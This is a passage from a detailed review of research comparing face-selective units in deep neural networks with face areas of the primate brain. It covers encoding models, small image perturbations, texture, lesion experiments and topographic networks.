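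The labels were correct for the known face, place and word areas. The method also suggested preferences for other regions, some for combinations of ideas such as tool use. Adeli and colleagues checked that the labels predicted responses to new images, in the same person and in others. The labels could be too narrow or too broad, since the earlier method that Golbari and colleagues tested went wrong by relying on strong activation alone, so they are best treated as hypotheses to test with new scans.

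The more flexible mapping is useful for predicting a region's responses, but it makes for a weaker test of whether the network resembles that region. If attention has to select and recombine the network's features before they predict the region well, the good prediction is partly due to the attention mechanism.

### Small changes to a picture

Models with equally accurate predictions for ordinary photographs may disagree about altered ones. McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes*, exploited this to compare encoding models of the FFA, PPA and EBA. They fitted 14 standard networks to NSD data by ridge regression and found almost no difference in accuracy between them. Then they searched for the slight change to each picture that would most alter the predicted response. A voxel's sensitivity is

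s = max |r(x) − r(x + δ)|, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where r(x) is the predicted response to picture x, δ is the change to its pixels, and ε limits the size of the change. They mostly used ε = 5, which a small pilot experiment suggested was too slight for people to notice.

Almost invisible changes to an image could drastically alter an encoding model's predictions. One model of the FFA correctly predicted a strong response to a face, but after such a change its prediction was far outside the normal range. Shuffling the pixels of the change, which keeps its size but destroys its structure, removed nearly all the effect.

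Changes designed for one standard network usually had little effect on another. The researchers also compared all the directions in which each model was most sensitive and found very little overlap. Fourteen models can therefore agree on ordinary photographs while relying on different features. If so, at most a few of them can be relying on the features the brain uses.

McNeal and Ratan Murty then tested versions of ResNet-50 whose training had included pictures altered to mislead them. These robust networks predicted brain responses about as accurately as the standard ones, but shifting their predictions took much larger changes to a picture. The changes also carried over better to other models, especially other robust ones, and made sense to a human viewer. Changes meant to raise the FFA's response made a picture more face-like, and those for the EBA emphasized body parts. Those for the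 PPA turned people into parts of the background, which fits Dipani and Ratan Murty's finding that people in a scene reduce its response.

The robust networks are better candidates for predicting how the brain would respond to an altered picture, but McNeal and Ratan Murty did not scan people viewing the altered pictures. Nobody knows how much such changes would affect voxel responses, so a network's stability doesn't prove that it resembles the brain. The sensible-looking changes could also be a by-product of robust training, which forces a network to rely on features that only a visible change can alter.

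Recordings from monkeys support the general point that predictive accuracy isn't enough. In the Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026), leading models seemed to predict neural activity equally well, but differences emerged when researchers used each model to synthesize images intended to control the firing of neurons precisely and showed those images to monkeys. Using the same method with face-selective regions in people would be a much stronger test of the robust networks than more predictions.

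### Shared texture

Networks may also resemble brains for a reason that has little to do with recognizing objects. *Shared texture-like representations, not global form, underlie deep neural network alignment* (August 2026) attributes the fit between networks and human visual processing to texture rather than overall shape. One motivation is that improving a network's object recognition doesn't reliably improve its predictions of neural responses.

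An earlier experiment shows how researchers can separate the two. Loke, Soerensen and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Neural Networks Are Predictive of Neural Data Through Textures*, took 200 photographs and made a texture version of each. The technique they used describes a picture's texture by how often pairs of a network's channels are active together:

G_ij = Σ_p F_ip × F_jp

Here F_ip is the response of channel i at position p, and the sum runs over all positions. Because the sum does not depend on where each response occurred, a new picture can have nearly the same values of G as the original but none of its objects. If the original is a portrait, the new picture might contain patches of skin and hair in no recognizable arrangement.

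Loke and colleagues showed the pictures to 57 people and recorded their brains' electrical activity through the scalp using electroencephalography (EEG). They used five kinds of network to predict similarities between the EEG responses. When people viewed the original photographs, a network's responses to the texture versions predicted the EEG almost as well as its responses to the originals did. The predictions were most accurate when people viewed the texture versions.

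If this holds for fMRI, the 0.58 for FFA-1 could come largely from units and voxels responding to the same local features, such as skin, hair and rounded edges, regardless of their arrangement. Texture would also help explain why the face units that Janini and Cichy studied responded poorly to line drawings of faces. It might partly explain the mismatch over clothing too, since fabric has a distinctive texture.

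Texture can't fully explain what the FFA does, because the FFA responds more to line drawings of faces, which have no skin or hair, than to objects. EEG is also a poor guide to the FFA. Loke and colleagues used 22 electrodes over the back of the head, which pick up signals from much of the visual cortex, including early areas where local features matter most. Researchers could settle the question for face areas by making texture versions of the 515 NSD photographs and checking how well a network's face units still predict the FFA's responses to the originals.

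Networks and people might not represent textures in the same way, even if both rely on texture. De Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues (2026) examined the same kind of channel statistics in a range of networks and found that these statistics did not align well with how people perceive textures (*Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks*).

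## What fails when face-selective units are removed

A group of units can predict the FFA's responses well even if the network doesn't use their preference for faces. To find out whether it does, researchers set the units' outputs to zero and measure which abilities get worse. Removing face-selective units causes specific impairments, but these depend on the task the network has learned. In one network, recognition of dog breeds was among the abilities that declined most.

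### Lesions in a network trained without labels

Prince and colleagues tested the AlexNet they had trained without labels. Because this network does not output labels, they measured recognition by freezing its weights and training one extra layer to assign ImageNet's 1,000 labels from the activity in fc7. A penalty on the extra layer's weights left 85.4% of them close to zero, so each label depended on relatively few units. This reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. The intact network's top-5 accuracy, the share of pictures for which the correct label is among the five highest-ranked, averaged 61.5%.

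They then set every face-selective unit in all seven layers to zero and tested the network again without retraining it. They did the same for body, scene and word units.

| Units removed | Classes with the largest losses |
|---|---|
| Face | Several dog breeds; objects pictured with people, such as "seat belt" and "cradle" |
| Body | Animals and clothing |
| Scene | Some places and large objects |
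| Word | Insects, "padlock", "wallet" and "dust jacket" |

Prince and colleagues used half of the test pictures to find the ten classes that lost the most accuracy when the face units were removed, and the other half to measure the loss. Top-5 accuracy on those classes fell by an average of 53.2 percentage points without the face units, but rose by 2.4 points without the scene units. Across all 1,000 classes, the losses from removing each set of units correlated at −0.21, so the network relies on face units and scene units for different classes.

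As a control, the researchers removed the same number of randomly chosen units from each layer. The damage then varied little from class to class, so the specific losses came from removing units with similar preferences, not simply from the number removed.

The classes that most strongly activated a group of units in the intact network tended to lose the most accuracy when that group was removed. The correlation between activation and change in accuracy averaged −0.57 over the four groups, which accounts for about a third of the variation. Some correlation is unavoidable, because setting a silent unit to zero changes nothing. But a strong response could have had little effect on accuracy if later layers made little use of it. The correlation was nearly as strong (−0.54) when Prince and colleagues removed only the 1% most face-selective units in each layer.

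ImageNet has no "face" category, so the experiment could not have revealed a loss of face recognition. It showed that the network uses its face units to recognize dogs, which fits Janini and Cichy's finding that such units respond to animal faces. The losses for "seat belt" and "cradle" suggest that the network also uses the presence of a person to identify some objects. A person with damage to their face area would probably still recognize a seat belt, since they can identify the belt itself.

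Although these units respond selectively to faces in a localizer, "face unit" is therefore a poor description of what they do in this network. A more direct test would be to train the extra layer to detect faces or tell people apart, and then repeat the lesions.

### Networks that have to recognize faces

In *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022) trained a single VGG16 network to both recognize individual faces and categorize objects. Both tasks could use every channel in the shared layers, and none were reserved for faces.

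To test whether the network used different channels for faces and objects, the researchers ranked the channels by how much removing them impaired each task. They then removed the most important channels for one task and tested the network on both. Removing the channels most important for faces made the network much worse at identifying people but impaired object categorization far less. Removing the channels most important for objects had the opposite effect.

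This pattern is called a double dissociation. If faces were simply harder to recognize than objects, that could explain why one lesion harms only face recognition, but not why a second lesion mainly harms object recognition. Dobs and colleagues also found varying degrees of separation between other categories, so the tendency isn't unique to faces.

The network may separate the two tasks because they need different features. One argument for this is that networks trained only on objects are poor at telling people apart. *Face processing emerges from object-trained convolutional neural networks* argues instead that such networks can adapt to identify faces. The disagreement is partly about how much adaptation to allow. Xu and colleagues, for example, could identify people from features learned without faces, but only after training a new classifier on photographs of those people.

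Separate tasks don't always produce specialized parts. In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) studied small artificial networks and found that even separate modules did not always take on different jobs. The modules specialized only when features of the environment were meaningfully separable, and specialization was more likely when the network's resources were limited. Faces and objects may be unusually separable in this sense.

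Dobs and colleagues chose channels by their importance for performance, without checking whether those channels preferred faces. Lado and Dobs compared selectivity measures with a ranking based on lesions and found that the most important channels are not always the most selective. The double dissociation therefore shows that the network relies on different channels for face and object recognition, but a localizer might not identify the channels that face recognition depends on.

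AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, used a localizer to choose units in Topo-Omni, a modified version of a general-purpose model that takes in video, sound and text. When they suppressed the 10% most face-selective units in the part that processes images, the network's accuracy at classifying pictures of faces fell almost to zero, but its accuracy on bodies, scenes and objects was largely unaffected. Suppressing the units selective for those other categories only slightly reduced its accuracy on faces.

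The researchers also tested the opposite of removal by pushing face-selective units towards the activity that faces normally produce. When they did this to 15% of the units, the model detected a face in nearly every picture, whatever the picture showed. Driving the body, scene or object units had a much weaker effect.

This is the most direct evidence that a preference for faces can indicate a function, although the preference was modest, with a d′ of 0.36 for the model's face region. The function was face detection. AlKhamissi and colleagues call it "face identification", but the model only had to name a picture's category, not say whose face it was.

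### Damage and stimulation in the brain

People with prosopagnosia have great difficulty recognizing others by their faces, sometimes after damage to the underside of the brain. They can usually tell that they are looking at a face, and many recognize objects fairly well. In 1997 Morris Moscovitch and colleagues described the reverse pattern in a man known as C.K., who had severe trouble recognizing objects after a head injury but recognized upright faces normally.

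The VGG16 without its face channels most closely matches prosopagnosia, because it loses the ability to tell people apart. Topo-Omni's loss is more like what happens when researchers use a drug to temporarily inactivate the ML patch in monkeys. The monkeys become worse at finding faces in natural scenes, but not at finding bodies or objects. Inactivating areas outside ML does not impair face detection.

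A lesion in a network is also much cleaner than one in a brain. Researchers can zero only the units they choose and test the network immediately. Damage from a stroke or head injury rarely matches the borders of a face area, and patients may have had years to adapt before anyone tests them.

Face selectivity does not fully predict function in the brain either. *Fast temporal dynamics and causal relevance of face processing* describes a patient with electrodes at three face-selective sites in the FFA. Current at one site distorted the faces he was looking at, including his own in a mirror and a cartoon drawn on paper, and made him see a face when his eyes were closed. Current at the other two sites, a centimetre away, had no such effect, although a localizer would have labelled all three sites face-selective. These results come from one person.

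Stimulation can also affect categories that the neurons don't prefer. In *It is not just the category*, researchers stimulated a body-selective patch in macaques while they categorized pictures. The current changed the monkeys' choices for inanimate objects as well as for bodies. The effect also depended on where the choice targets appeared and, in the one monkey tested for this, on moving the stimulation site by a few millimetres.

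### Networks with little class selectivity

The strongest evidence against a link between selectivity and function comes from ordinary image classifiers. In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) asked whether a unit's selectivity predicts how much its removal impairs the network. They measured selectivity with the index that Gale and colleagues call CCMAS, which compares a unit's response to its preferred class with its response to all other classes. They then removed units, or whole channels in convolutional networks, one at a time and measured how much the network's overall error increased.

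In a small network that classified handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so removing the more selective channels tended to do less harm. The early layers accounted for most of the negative correlation, and later layers showed no relationship. In a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, highly selective channels were no more important than others.

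Overall error is a poor measure of specialized damage. If a lesion cut a network's accuracy on one ImageNet class from 80% to zero and left the other 999 unchanged, overall accuracy would fall by only 0.08 percentage points. Removing one unit may also have little effect because other units carry the same information. Prince and colleagues avoided both problems by removing whole groups of similar units and measuring each class separately.

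Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, point out a further limitation. Removing a unit from a trained network can't show whether the network needed to develop selective units in the first place, because the rest of the network learned to work with that unit present. They therefore controlled selectivity during training, by minimizing

L = classification error − α × mean SI

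Here SI is the same selectivity index as before. A negative α penalizes class selectivity, and a positive one rewards it.

| Network and pictures | Reduction in mean class selectivity | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 1.6-fold | Gain of 2 points |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 3-fold | No significant change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | About 2.5-fold | None |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | About 20-fold | Loss of about 2% |
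| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 5-fold | Loss of 0.5% |

Even the smallest tested increase in selectivity significantly reduced ResNet18's accuracy, and the largest lowered it from 51.6% with ordinary training to about 25%.

The penalty on selectivity in single units might only spread that selectivity across several units. To check, Leavitt and Morcos searched for the weighted combination of units with the highest class selectivity. This maximum also fell as the penalty grew, so the selectivity had not simply spread across units. The exception was the last two convolutional layers, where the maximum barely changed. This exception matters for face units because they are most common in late layers.

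These experiments show that a network can classify images well with very little class selectivity in its units. Selective units may be only one of several ways to do the task, so finding them in a network does not prove that the task requires them. But the lesion results show that a network with selective units can depend on them.

### A class is narrower than a domain

The index used in these experiments is also narrower than a measure of face preference, because it compares one class with all the others and faces appear in many classes. Human faces appear in photographs of seat belts and trombones, and dog faces appear in photographs of many breeds.

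CIFAR-10 makes the difference easy to calculate, because six of its classes are animals and four are vehicles. Suppose a unit responds 10 to every animal class and 1 to every vehicle class. Its mean response to animals is ten times its mean response to vehicles, which gives an index of (10 − 1) / (10 + 1) = 0.82 for animals as a domain. For class selectivity, the comparison is between one animal class and the other nine classes, five of which are also animals. Their mean is (5 × 10 + 4 × 1) / 9 = 6, so the class index is only

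(10 − 6) / (10 + 6) = 0.25

A unit that responds twice as strongly to animals as to vehicles just meets the usual 2:1 threshold for a domain and has a class index of 0.125.

The two kinds of selectivity are still related. Units like these have a class index above zero, so a penalty on class selectivity also discourages them. ResNet20's mean index was 0.22 before the penalty, and a 2.5-fold cut brings it to about 0.09, too low for the average unit to have this simple kind of 2:1 preference for animals. But a small minority of units could stay selective with little effect on the mean. If face units make up 3% of a layer, they could keep a class index of 0.25 and add less than 0.01 to the layer's mean.

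Morcos and colleagues say that they examined selectivity for classes, not features, and that their results may not extend to feature selectivity. The next step would be to train a network on varied photographs with the class-selectivity penalty, run a face localizer on it, and remove any face units that remain. Penalizing face selectivity would be a more direct test.

### Several kinds of information in one unit

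Single units are hard to label even in a network trained only on faces. In *Single Unit Status in Deep Convolutional Neural Network Codes for Face Identification*, Parde, Hill and colleagues (2020) used 22,357 pictures of 3,531 people to study the 512 units in the top layer of a network trained to identify people. They measured how much of the variation in each unit's response was related to the person's identity, gender and head angle.

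| Property | Units with a significant effect | Average share of a unit's variation | Performance with all 512 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 100% | 69.1% | Almost perfect |
| Gender | 71.5% | 0.45% | 91.1% correct |
| Viewpoint | 54.7% | 0.20% | Within 7.35 degrees |

The 69.1% figure for identity is somewhat inflated, because with 3,531 people and only about six pictures of each, chance alone would produce a share of about 16%. A standard correction lowers the figure to about 63%, which is still far above the other two.

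Most units therefore respond to a mixture of properties. Gender and viewpoint are hard to detect from any one unit but easy to read from the whole layer. Parde and colleagues conclude that meaning lies in directions in the space of all 512 responses, and that no unit's response can be interpreted alone.

Information about identity was spread across so many units that hardly any particular unit mattered. Parde and colleagues kept only random subsets of units and measured how often two pictures of the same person were rated more alike than two pictures of different people, where guessing gives 0.5. The result was close to 1 with all 512 units, 0.95 with 16 and still 0.72 with two. The units' responses were almost uncorrelated, so each contributed different information.

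Wang and colleagues' face-trained VGG-16 was less resilient than Parde and colleagues' network. With 10% of its units removed at random, it still told people apart well, but with 70% or more removed it no longer could. This is probably because Wang and colleagues removed units after every convolutional layer, so the losses accumulated from layer to layer, whereas Parde and colleagues sampled units from the top of an intact network. At every level of damage in Wang and colleagues' experiment, only the identity-selective units contributed to telling people apart.

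These results weaken the case for labelling individual units "gender units" or "viewpoint units". They provide little evidence about whether separate units process faces and objects, because Parde and colleagues' network dealt only with faces. A network could use largely separate units for faces and objects and still mix all its information about a face within the same units.

### Information that nobody may be using

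Neuroscientists have had a similar argument about the FFA for decades. Patterns of activity there reveal whether a person is looking at, for example, a house or a chair, and some researchers have taken this as evidence against a specialized face area. In *Functionally localized representations contain distributed information*, Blauch, Aminoff and Tarr tested this reasoning on VGG-Face, a network that is specialized for faces because it was trained only to identify people.

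Researchers recorded how the 4,096 units just below a deep vision network's output layer responded to 80 pictures each of faces, body parts, objects and scenes. Simple classifiers trained on these responses could separate faces from everything else, scenes from objects, and scenes from body parts without error. They were less accurate, but still above chance, for body parts versus objects and for pairs of ImageNet classes.

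The same was true of AlexNet's output units, each of which stands for a single class. On average, a unit's response distinguished its own class from another no better than it distinguished two other classes from each other (p = 0.57). Localized and distributed information can therefore exist in the same units, so finding information about chairs in a face area does not refute the area's specialization for faces.

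The argument assumes that pictures of chairs reach the fusiform face area (FFA). Blauch and colleagues acknowledge that the brain might filter out most non-face images earlier, with a fast face detector. Their result shows only that this particular objection fails, not that the FFA is specialized. The lesions in the label-free AlexNet show that recognizing a given class depends much more on some units than on others, which decoding can't show. Prince and colleagues conclude that information can be widely distributed even when the system reads it from only a few places.

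### Equally good models of the FFA, different lesions

The same distinction applies to encoding models. In *Representation with a capital ‘R’*, Prince, Alvarez and Konkle separate information that is present in a system from information that the system uses. They show that two models can predict the FFA about equally well using units with different roles in recognition.

Two models predicted the average response of the right FFA-1 in one participant of the Natural Scenes Dataset from the 4,096 units in fc6 of a standard label-trained AlexNet. One used ridge regression and allowed negative weights, while the other used the lasso with only positive weights. Their predictions were similarly accurate on 1,000 new photographs.

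For each model, the researchers then removed from AlexNet the 1% of units with the largest absolute weights, about 41 units, and measured the loss of accuracy on each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The two models' losses correlated at only 0.149, so they shared about 2% of their variation. Several of the classes that lost the most accuracy under the sparse positive model had faces in their pictures, such as "trombone" and "balance beam". Those that lost the most under the ridge model included "container ship" and "pole".

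Negative weights may explain the result for container ships. The ridge model can give a large negative weight to a unit that responds to open water, as in the imaginary example of the scene unit, and removing that unit would harm ship recognition. The top 1% of units may also account for a much smaller share of the ridge model's prediction than of the sparse model's. The comparison between the two models is therefore a little uneven, and it covers one region in one person.

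It still shows that we can't tell from predictive accuracy which units in a network play the role of the FFA. Neither list of classes looks much like prosopagnosia, since trombones and container ships are objects. A fairer comparison would again need a network that has learned to recognize people, so that we could remove each model's most important units and test whether face recognition fails.

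## Whether face-selective units cluster like face patches

An ordinary network can have many face-selective units but no face patch, because the units in layers such as fc6 have no positions. In *Modeling Category-Selective Cortical Regions with Topographic Variational Autoencoders*, Keller, Gao and Welling (2021) arranged the 4,096 fc6 units of a standard AlexNet in a 64 by 64 grid and coloured each by its selectivity for faces. The face-selective units were scattered at random across the grid.

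Topographic networks give each unit a position on a simulated sheet and train neighbouring units to respond alike. The usual reason for this training is that nerve fibres take up space and use energy, and the brain can keep them short by placing neurons with similar responses close together. If training neighbours to respond alike is enough to gather face-selective units into patches, the brain may not need a special mechanism for placing them.

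### A training loss that depends on distance

Lee and DiCarlo (2019), in *Topographic Deep Artificial Neural Networks (TDANNs) predict face selectivity topography*, built an early topographic network from AlexNet. They gave each fc6 unit a random position on a flat "tissue map" and trained the network on ImageNet's 1,000 labels. They added a penalty for when the similarity between units' responses did not fall with distance on the map as it does in recordings from macaque IT.

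Lee and DiCarlo's ten networks each started from different random weights. The face-selective units formed clusters like the middle face patches in macaques. Lee and DiCarlo also divided the map into squares of 0.5 by 0.5 mm and calculated the share of units in each square that were face-selective. This share fell with distance from the centre of a cluster at about the same rate as in the monkeys.

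The last result is less impressive than it looks, because the distances in the penalty came from macaque recordings. But the penalty doesn't refer to faces, and ImageNet has no face label, so the existence of a face cluster is a real finding.

Lee, DiCarlo and others developed the approach in a 2020 preprint on the macaque face-processing network. According to *Cortical topographic motifs emerge in a self-organized map of object space* (Doshi and Konkle, 2023), Lee and colleagues arranged the units of AlexNet's fully connected layers in grids and found clusters of face-selective units that were connected from one layer to the next. These connections roughly correspond to those between macaque patches. When Keller and colleagues rebuilt the 2020 model, they followed its training recipe of ImageNet plus one extra class of faces. The 2020 model was therefore trained directly to separate faces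 from everything else, unlike the 2019 version.

Margalit, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *A Unifying Framework for Functional Organization*, compare the 2020 spatial loss with a replacement of their own. For each pair of units i, let r_i be the correlation between their responses and d_i the distance between them. Closeness is then

D_i = 1 / (d_i + 1)

and the two losses, over n pairs, are

Absolute loss = (1/n) Σ |r_i − D_i|

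Relative loss = 1 − corr(r, D)

Suppose three pairs of units lie 1, 3 and 9 mm apart, giving closeness values of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1, and their responses correlate at 0.2, 0.1 and 0.04. The relative loss is zero because the correlations are exactly proportional to closeness. The absolute loss is 0.17 and would reach zero only if the correlations equalled the closeness values. The absolute loss causes problems on a small sheet. If no two units are more than 0.25 mm apart, every closeness value is at least 0.8, so it pushes all the units towards nearly identical responses.

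The network minimizes the spatial loss together with the loss for its ordinary task:

L = L_task + Σ_k α_k × SL_k

where SL_k is the spatial loss in layer k and α_k is its weight. When α is zero, only the task matters and selective units stay scattered. Raising α makes the maps smoother but leaves the network less free to learn features that help with the task. In the rebuilt 2020 model, the spatial term lowered accuracy on ImageNet from 45.5% to 40.5%.

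In Margalit and colleagues' model, the units keep the same positions on the sheet throughout training. The loss changes their weights, and so determines which positions become face-selective.

### One model for early and late visual cortex

Margalit and colleagues applied the relative loss to nearly all the convolutional layers of an 18-layer ResNet, which they trained on ImageNet without labels. They sized each layer's sheet by the area of the corresponding part of the human visual cortex. One late layer, with a sheet 70 mm across, represented the ventral temporal cortex (VTC), the region on the underside of the brain that contains the FFA and PPA.

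Convolution makes such a model awkward to build. Units in the same channel share their weights, so a change that makes one unit more like its neighbours also changes units elsewhere on the sheet. With an arbitrary layout, there may be no set of weights that makes every unit resemble its neighbours. The researchers therefore trained an ordinary network first and swapped its units' positions until nearby units responded similarly to striped patterns. They then fixed the positions, randomized the weights and retrained the network with the full loss. Stripes contain nothing face-like, so this step is unlikely to have built in a face patch.

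They compared the late layer with scans of the eight people in the Natural Scenes Dataset, using the fLoc localizer for both. They defined a patch as a continuous area of strongly selective units or voxels covering at least 100 mm². They also tested two rival models: an Interactive Topographic Network, which favours short connections between layers, and a self-organising map, which is a grid fitted to the features of an already trained network.

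| Model | Number of patches | Size of patches |
|---|---|---|
| Network with the relative spatial loss | No significant difference from people | No significant difference from people |
| Same network without a spatial loss | No patches | No patches |
| Interactive Topographic Network | More than twice as many as in people | Similar to people |
| Self-organising map | Similar to people | Too large |

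Margalit and colleagues chose α = 0.25 by comparing networks with brain data, including data on patches, so the match in the first row is not an independent prediction. It is more impressive that the same value also suits an early layer. In the primary visual cortex, neighbouring cells prefer edges at similar angles, and the preferred angles rotate around points called pinwheels. The early layer developed a similar map, with 2.0 to 2.3 pinwheels in an area where a macaque has about 3.1. Its pinwheel density was closest to the macaque's at the same α that best matched the patches.

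The model's patches were arranged only partly like those in people. Margalit and colleagues measured how well the share of face-selective units in each 10 mm square predicted the share selective for another category, on a scale where 0.5 means no relationship and 1 means perfect overlap. Faces and bodies scored 0.66 to 0.72 in people and 0.63 to 0.71 in the model. Faces and places scored 0.40 to 0.45 in people but only 0.14 to 0.26 in the model, so they were too far apart in the model. The model also had a large place patch in the middle of the sheet with face patches on either side, which people don't have. It had object patches too, which the researchers did not find in people's ventral temporal cortex.

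Networks trained on ImageNet or Ecoset developed realistic maps in both the early and the late layer, but networks trained on noise or simple artificial patterns did so only in the early layer. A spatial loss can't create a face patch unless the training images also lead the network to learn features that distinguish faces.

The training task seemed to matter too. At α = 0.25, networks trained with labels had no category-selective patches, and neither did most networks with the absolute loss. This is surprising, since Lee and DiCarlo found face clusters in a label-trained AlexNet. The two results may be compatible, because the best value of α could depend on the task and the architecture. Margalit and colleagues' comparison shows that label training fails at the α that suits label-free training, but not that it can't produce patches.

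### Does the spatial loss change the features?

The spatial loss could simply arrange features that the network would have learned anyway, or it could change what the network learns. Margalit and colleagues found evidence of a change. They measured the effective dimensionality of each layer's activity,

ED = (Σ λ_i)² / Σ λ_i²

where λ_i is the amount of variation along dimension i. If ten dimensions share the variation equally, ED is 10, and if one dimension has nearly all of it, ED is close to 1. The human VTC averaged 16.7. The late layer averaged 27.8 without the spatial loss and 13.2 with it, so the spatial loss brought the network closer to the brain.

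When the researchers predicted neural responses with weighted sums of units, the spatial loss made no difference. But when they paired each unit with a single voxel, the topographic network's units matched their voxels considerably better than the other networks' units did. The match was again best at α = 0.25.

They conclude that the spatial loss makes the features themselves more like the brain's. Another possible explanation is that a voxel averages the activity of many neighbouring neurons. A unit whose neighbours respond as it does behaves more like such an average than an isolated unit would, even if its features are no more like those of real neurons. Pairing the units with single neurons would help distinguish the two explanations.

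The spatial loss also made the network worse at recognizing objects. A simple classifier trained on the network's output identified ImageNet objects with 43.9% accuracy, compared with 48.5% for the same network without the spatial loss.

### Mapping the features of a finished network

Doshi and Konkle left the network's features alone. They took a standard AlexNet, already trained with labels, and fitted a self-organising map to the activity of fc7. The map is a grid of 20 by 20 units, each with its own list of 4,096 weights, one for every fc7 unit. For each of 50,000 photographs, the algorithm finds the map unit whose weights are closest to the fc7 activity, then moves the weights of that unit and its neighbours closer still:

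w_i ← w_i + η × h_i × (x − w_i)

Here x is the fc7 activity, w_i is the weight vector of map unit i, η is the learning rate and h_i shrinks with distance from the closest unit. Neighbours end up with similar weights because the algorithm keeps moving their weights towards the fc7 activity for the same photographs.

The finished map had one cluster of face-selective units and one of scene-selective units. As in the human brain, the face cluster lay mainly within a larger area that responded more to animals than to objects. AlexNet's weights never changed, so its features must already have contained enough information to separate faces from other things. This fits the object-space account of face cells.

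The map also had a cluster for cars, which has no known equivalent in the brain, and no separate cluster for bodies. When Doshi and Konkle left faces out of the comparison, body-selective units appeared in the same place as the face-selective ones. They suspect the training images are responsible, since a category with more images takes up more of the map. They tried an AlexNet trained on Ecoset, but its map had no separate body cluster either.

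Keller and colleagues used a topographic version of the variational autoencoder. They gave it the output of AlexNet's last convolutional layer for photographs from ImageNet and a face collection, without labels. It had 4,096 units in a square grid whose opposite edges joined up. The activity of unit i is

t_i = (z_i − μ) / √s_i

where z_i belongs to that unit alone, μ is a learned constant, and s_i is a sum over the unit's neighbourhood. Adjacent units share most of the terms in that sum. When it is small, they all tend to respond strongly, though not necessarily in the same direction. The model therefore has a spatial structure without a separate penalty for distance.

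Units selective for faces, bodies and places formed clusters, and the face and body clusters overlapped. Keller and colleagues counted a unit as selective if its d′ was at least 0.85, a stricter threshold than most localizer studies use. The clusters had similar sizes and relative positions in four networks with different random starting weights. The face cluster looked much like the one in the rebuilt 2020 model, but they compared the two by eye and did not compare either with brain data.

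### A single sheet for sight, sound and language

These models have either a separate sheet for each layer or only one sheet. Topo-Omni, the 2026 model whose face units AlKhamissi and colleagues suppressed and stimulated, puts every layer on one continuous sheet, including the layers that process sound and language. The researchers started from a trained model and inserted an adjustable mapping after each layer to spread that layer's activity over its part of the sheet. They then trained the model further on 4,364 videos, with a relative spatial loss and a task loss that kept its captions close to the original model's.

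The face localizer identified a cluster of 339 units with a d′ of 0.36. The number of units seems to depend mostly on the cut-off, which was the top 1% for at least some categories. The other visual localizers gave similar numbers, from 261 to 353. The cluster's average responses to ten kinds of video and sound correlated at 0.88 with those of the human FFA.

Body-selective units also formed a cluster, with a d′ of 0.21, but it responded to faces about as strongly as to bodies. Its profile did not significantly match that of the human EBA (r = 0.38, p = 0.29). With only ten conditions, this test could easily miss a moderate resemblance, so the result does not rule one out. It still shows that a model can form a cluster whose units do not respond as the corresponding brain region does.

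The most useful comparison is with a control model that had the same extra training but no spatial loss. The control had about as many selective units, and they were about as selective, but they were scattered across the sheet. AlKhamissi and colleagues blurred both models' maps in the same way to imitate the resolution of fMRI, so although blurring can make scattered units look like small clusters, it can't explain the difference between the two models.

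The twin also resembled the brain about as closely on the other measures. Across the regions tested, the rank correlation between model and human profiles averaged 0.51 with the spatial loss and 0.49 without it. Scores for predicting FFA-1 responses were 0.742 with the loss and 0.740 without it. In Topo-Omni, the spatial loss determined where selective units were but had little effect on what they responded to. Margalit and colleagues found a larger effect on features, perhaps because their network had to learn its features and its map together from the beginning.

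### What clustering can and can't explain

Once a network has face-selective units, a rule that favours similar responses in neighbouring units will almost inevitably cluster some of them. A face cluster in a topographic network is therefore weak evidence that the brain's face patches form to save wiring. Any process that makes neighbouring units respond alike could produce such clusters, and Doshi and Konkle's map produced them without any measure of wiring.

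Margalit and colleagues estimated the length of the fibres needed to connect the most active units in successive layers. The fibres became shorter as α rose, although the network was not trained to shorten them. This supports the idea that smooth maps save wiring. However, the calculation covers only connections between layers, since the model has none within a layer, and it depends on an assumption about how the separate sheets lie next to each other.

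The rule also doesn't explain why some categories have patches and others don't. Smoothness produces object patches in Margalit and colleagues' model and a car cluster in Doshi and Konkle's map, but the brain seems to have neither. Faces appear far more often and for longer in people's visual experience than in ImageNet, which might account for part of the difference. Training a topographic network on Xu and colleagues' face-free photographs would be a good test of the role of experience. If the comparison with face-deprived monkeys holds, the network should develop patches for bodies and places but not for faces.

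Smoothness also poorly predicts the finer layout of the monkey brain. In *High-dimensional topographic organization of visual features in the primate temporal lobe*, Yao, Wen and colleagues (2023) scanned three monkeys and four people to map their preferences for 25 visual features taken from AlexNet. In the monkeys, the preferences varied slowly in one direction and rapidly at right angles to it. The researchers then trained 63 versions of an earlier topographic model, with the units arranged in the shape of the monkey's temporal lobe and various rules for how similarity should fall with distance. Face patches formed, but no version reproduced this pair of gradients.

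Yao and colleagues suggest that a category can occupy several separate areas because each area is a peak of the rapidly varying gradient. If so, a model without that gradient lacks one possible reason why macaques have a row of face patches instead of a single large patch. The human maps, by contrast, were largely indistinguishable from those of the models, so the same kind of rule might describe the human brain better than the macaque brain.

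A model that produced the correct number of patches would still not explain their different roles. ML, AL and AM respond differently as a head turns, but a smoothness rule applies equally to all face-selective units. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that Topo-Omni does not distinguish the FFA from the occipital face area. Models of other parts of the visual cortex have similar gaps. *Investigating action topography in visual cortex and deep artificial neural networks* reports that topographic networks reproduce the animate-inanimate division on the underside of the brain but not the action-based layout on its side, where tool and hand areas lie.

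### Why patches form in the same places

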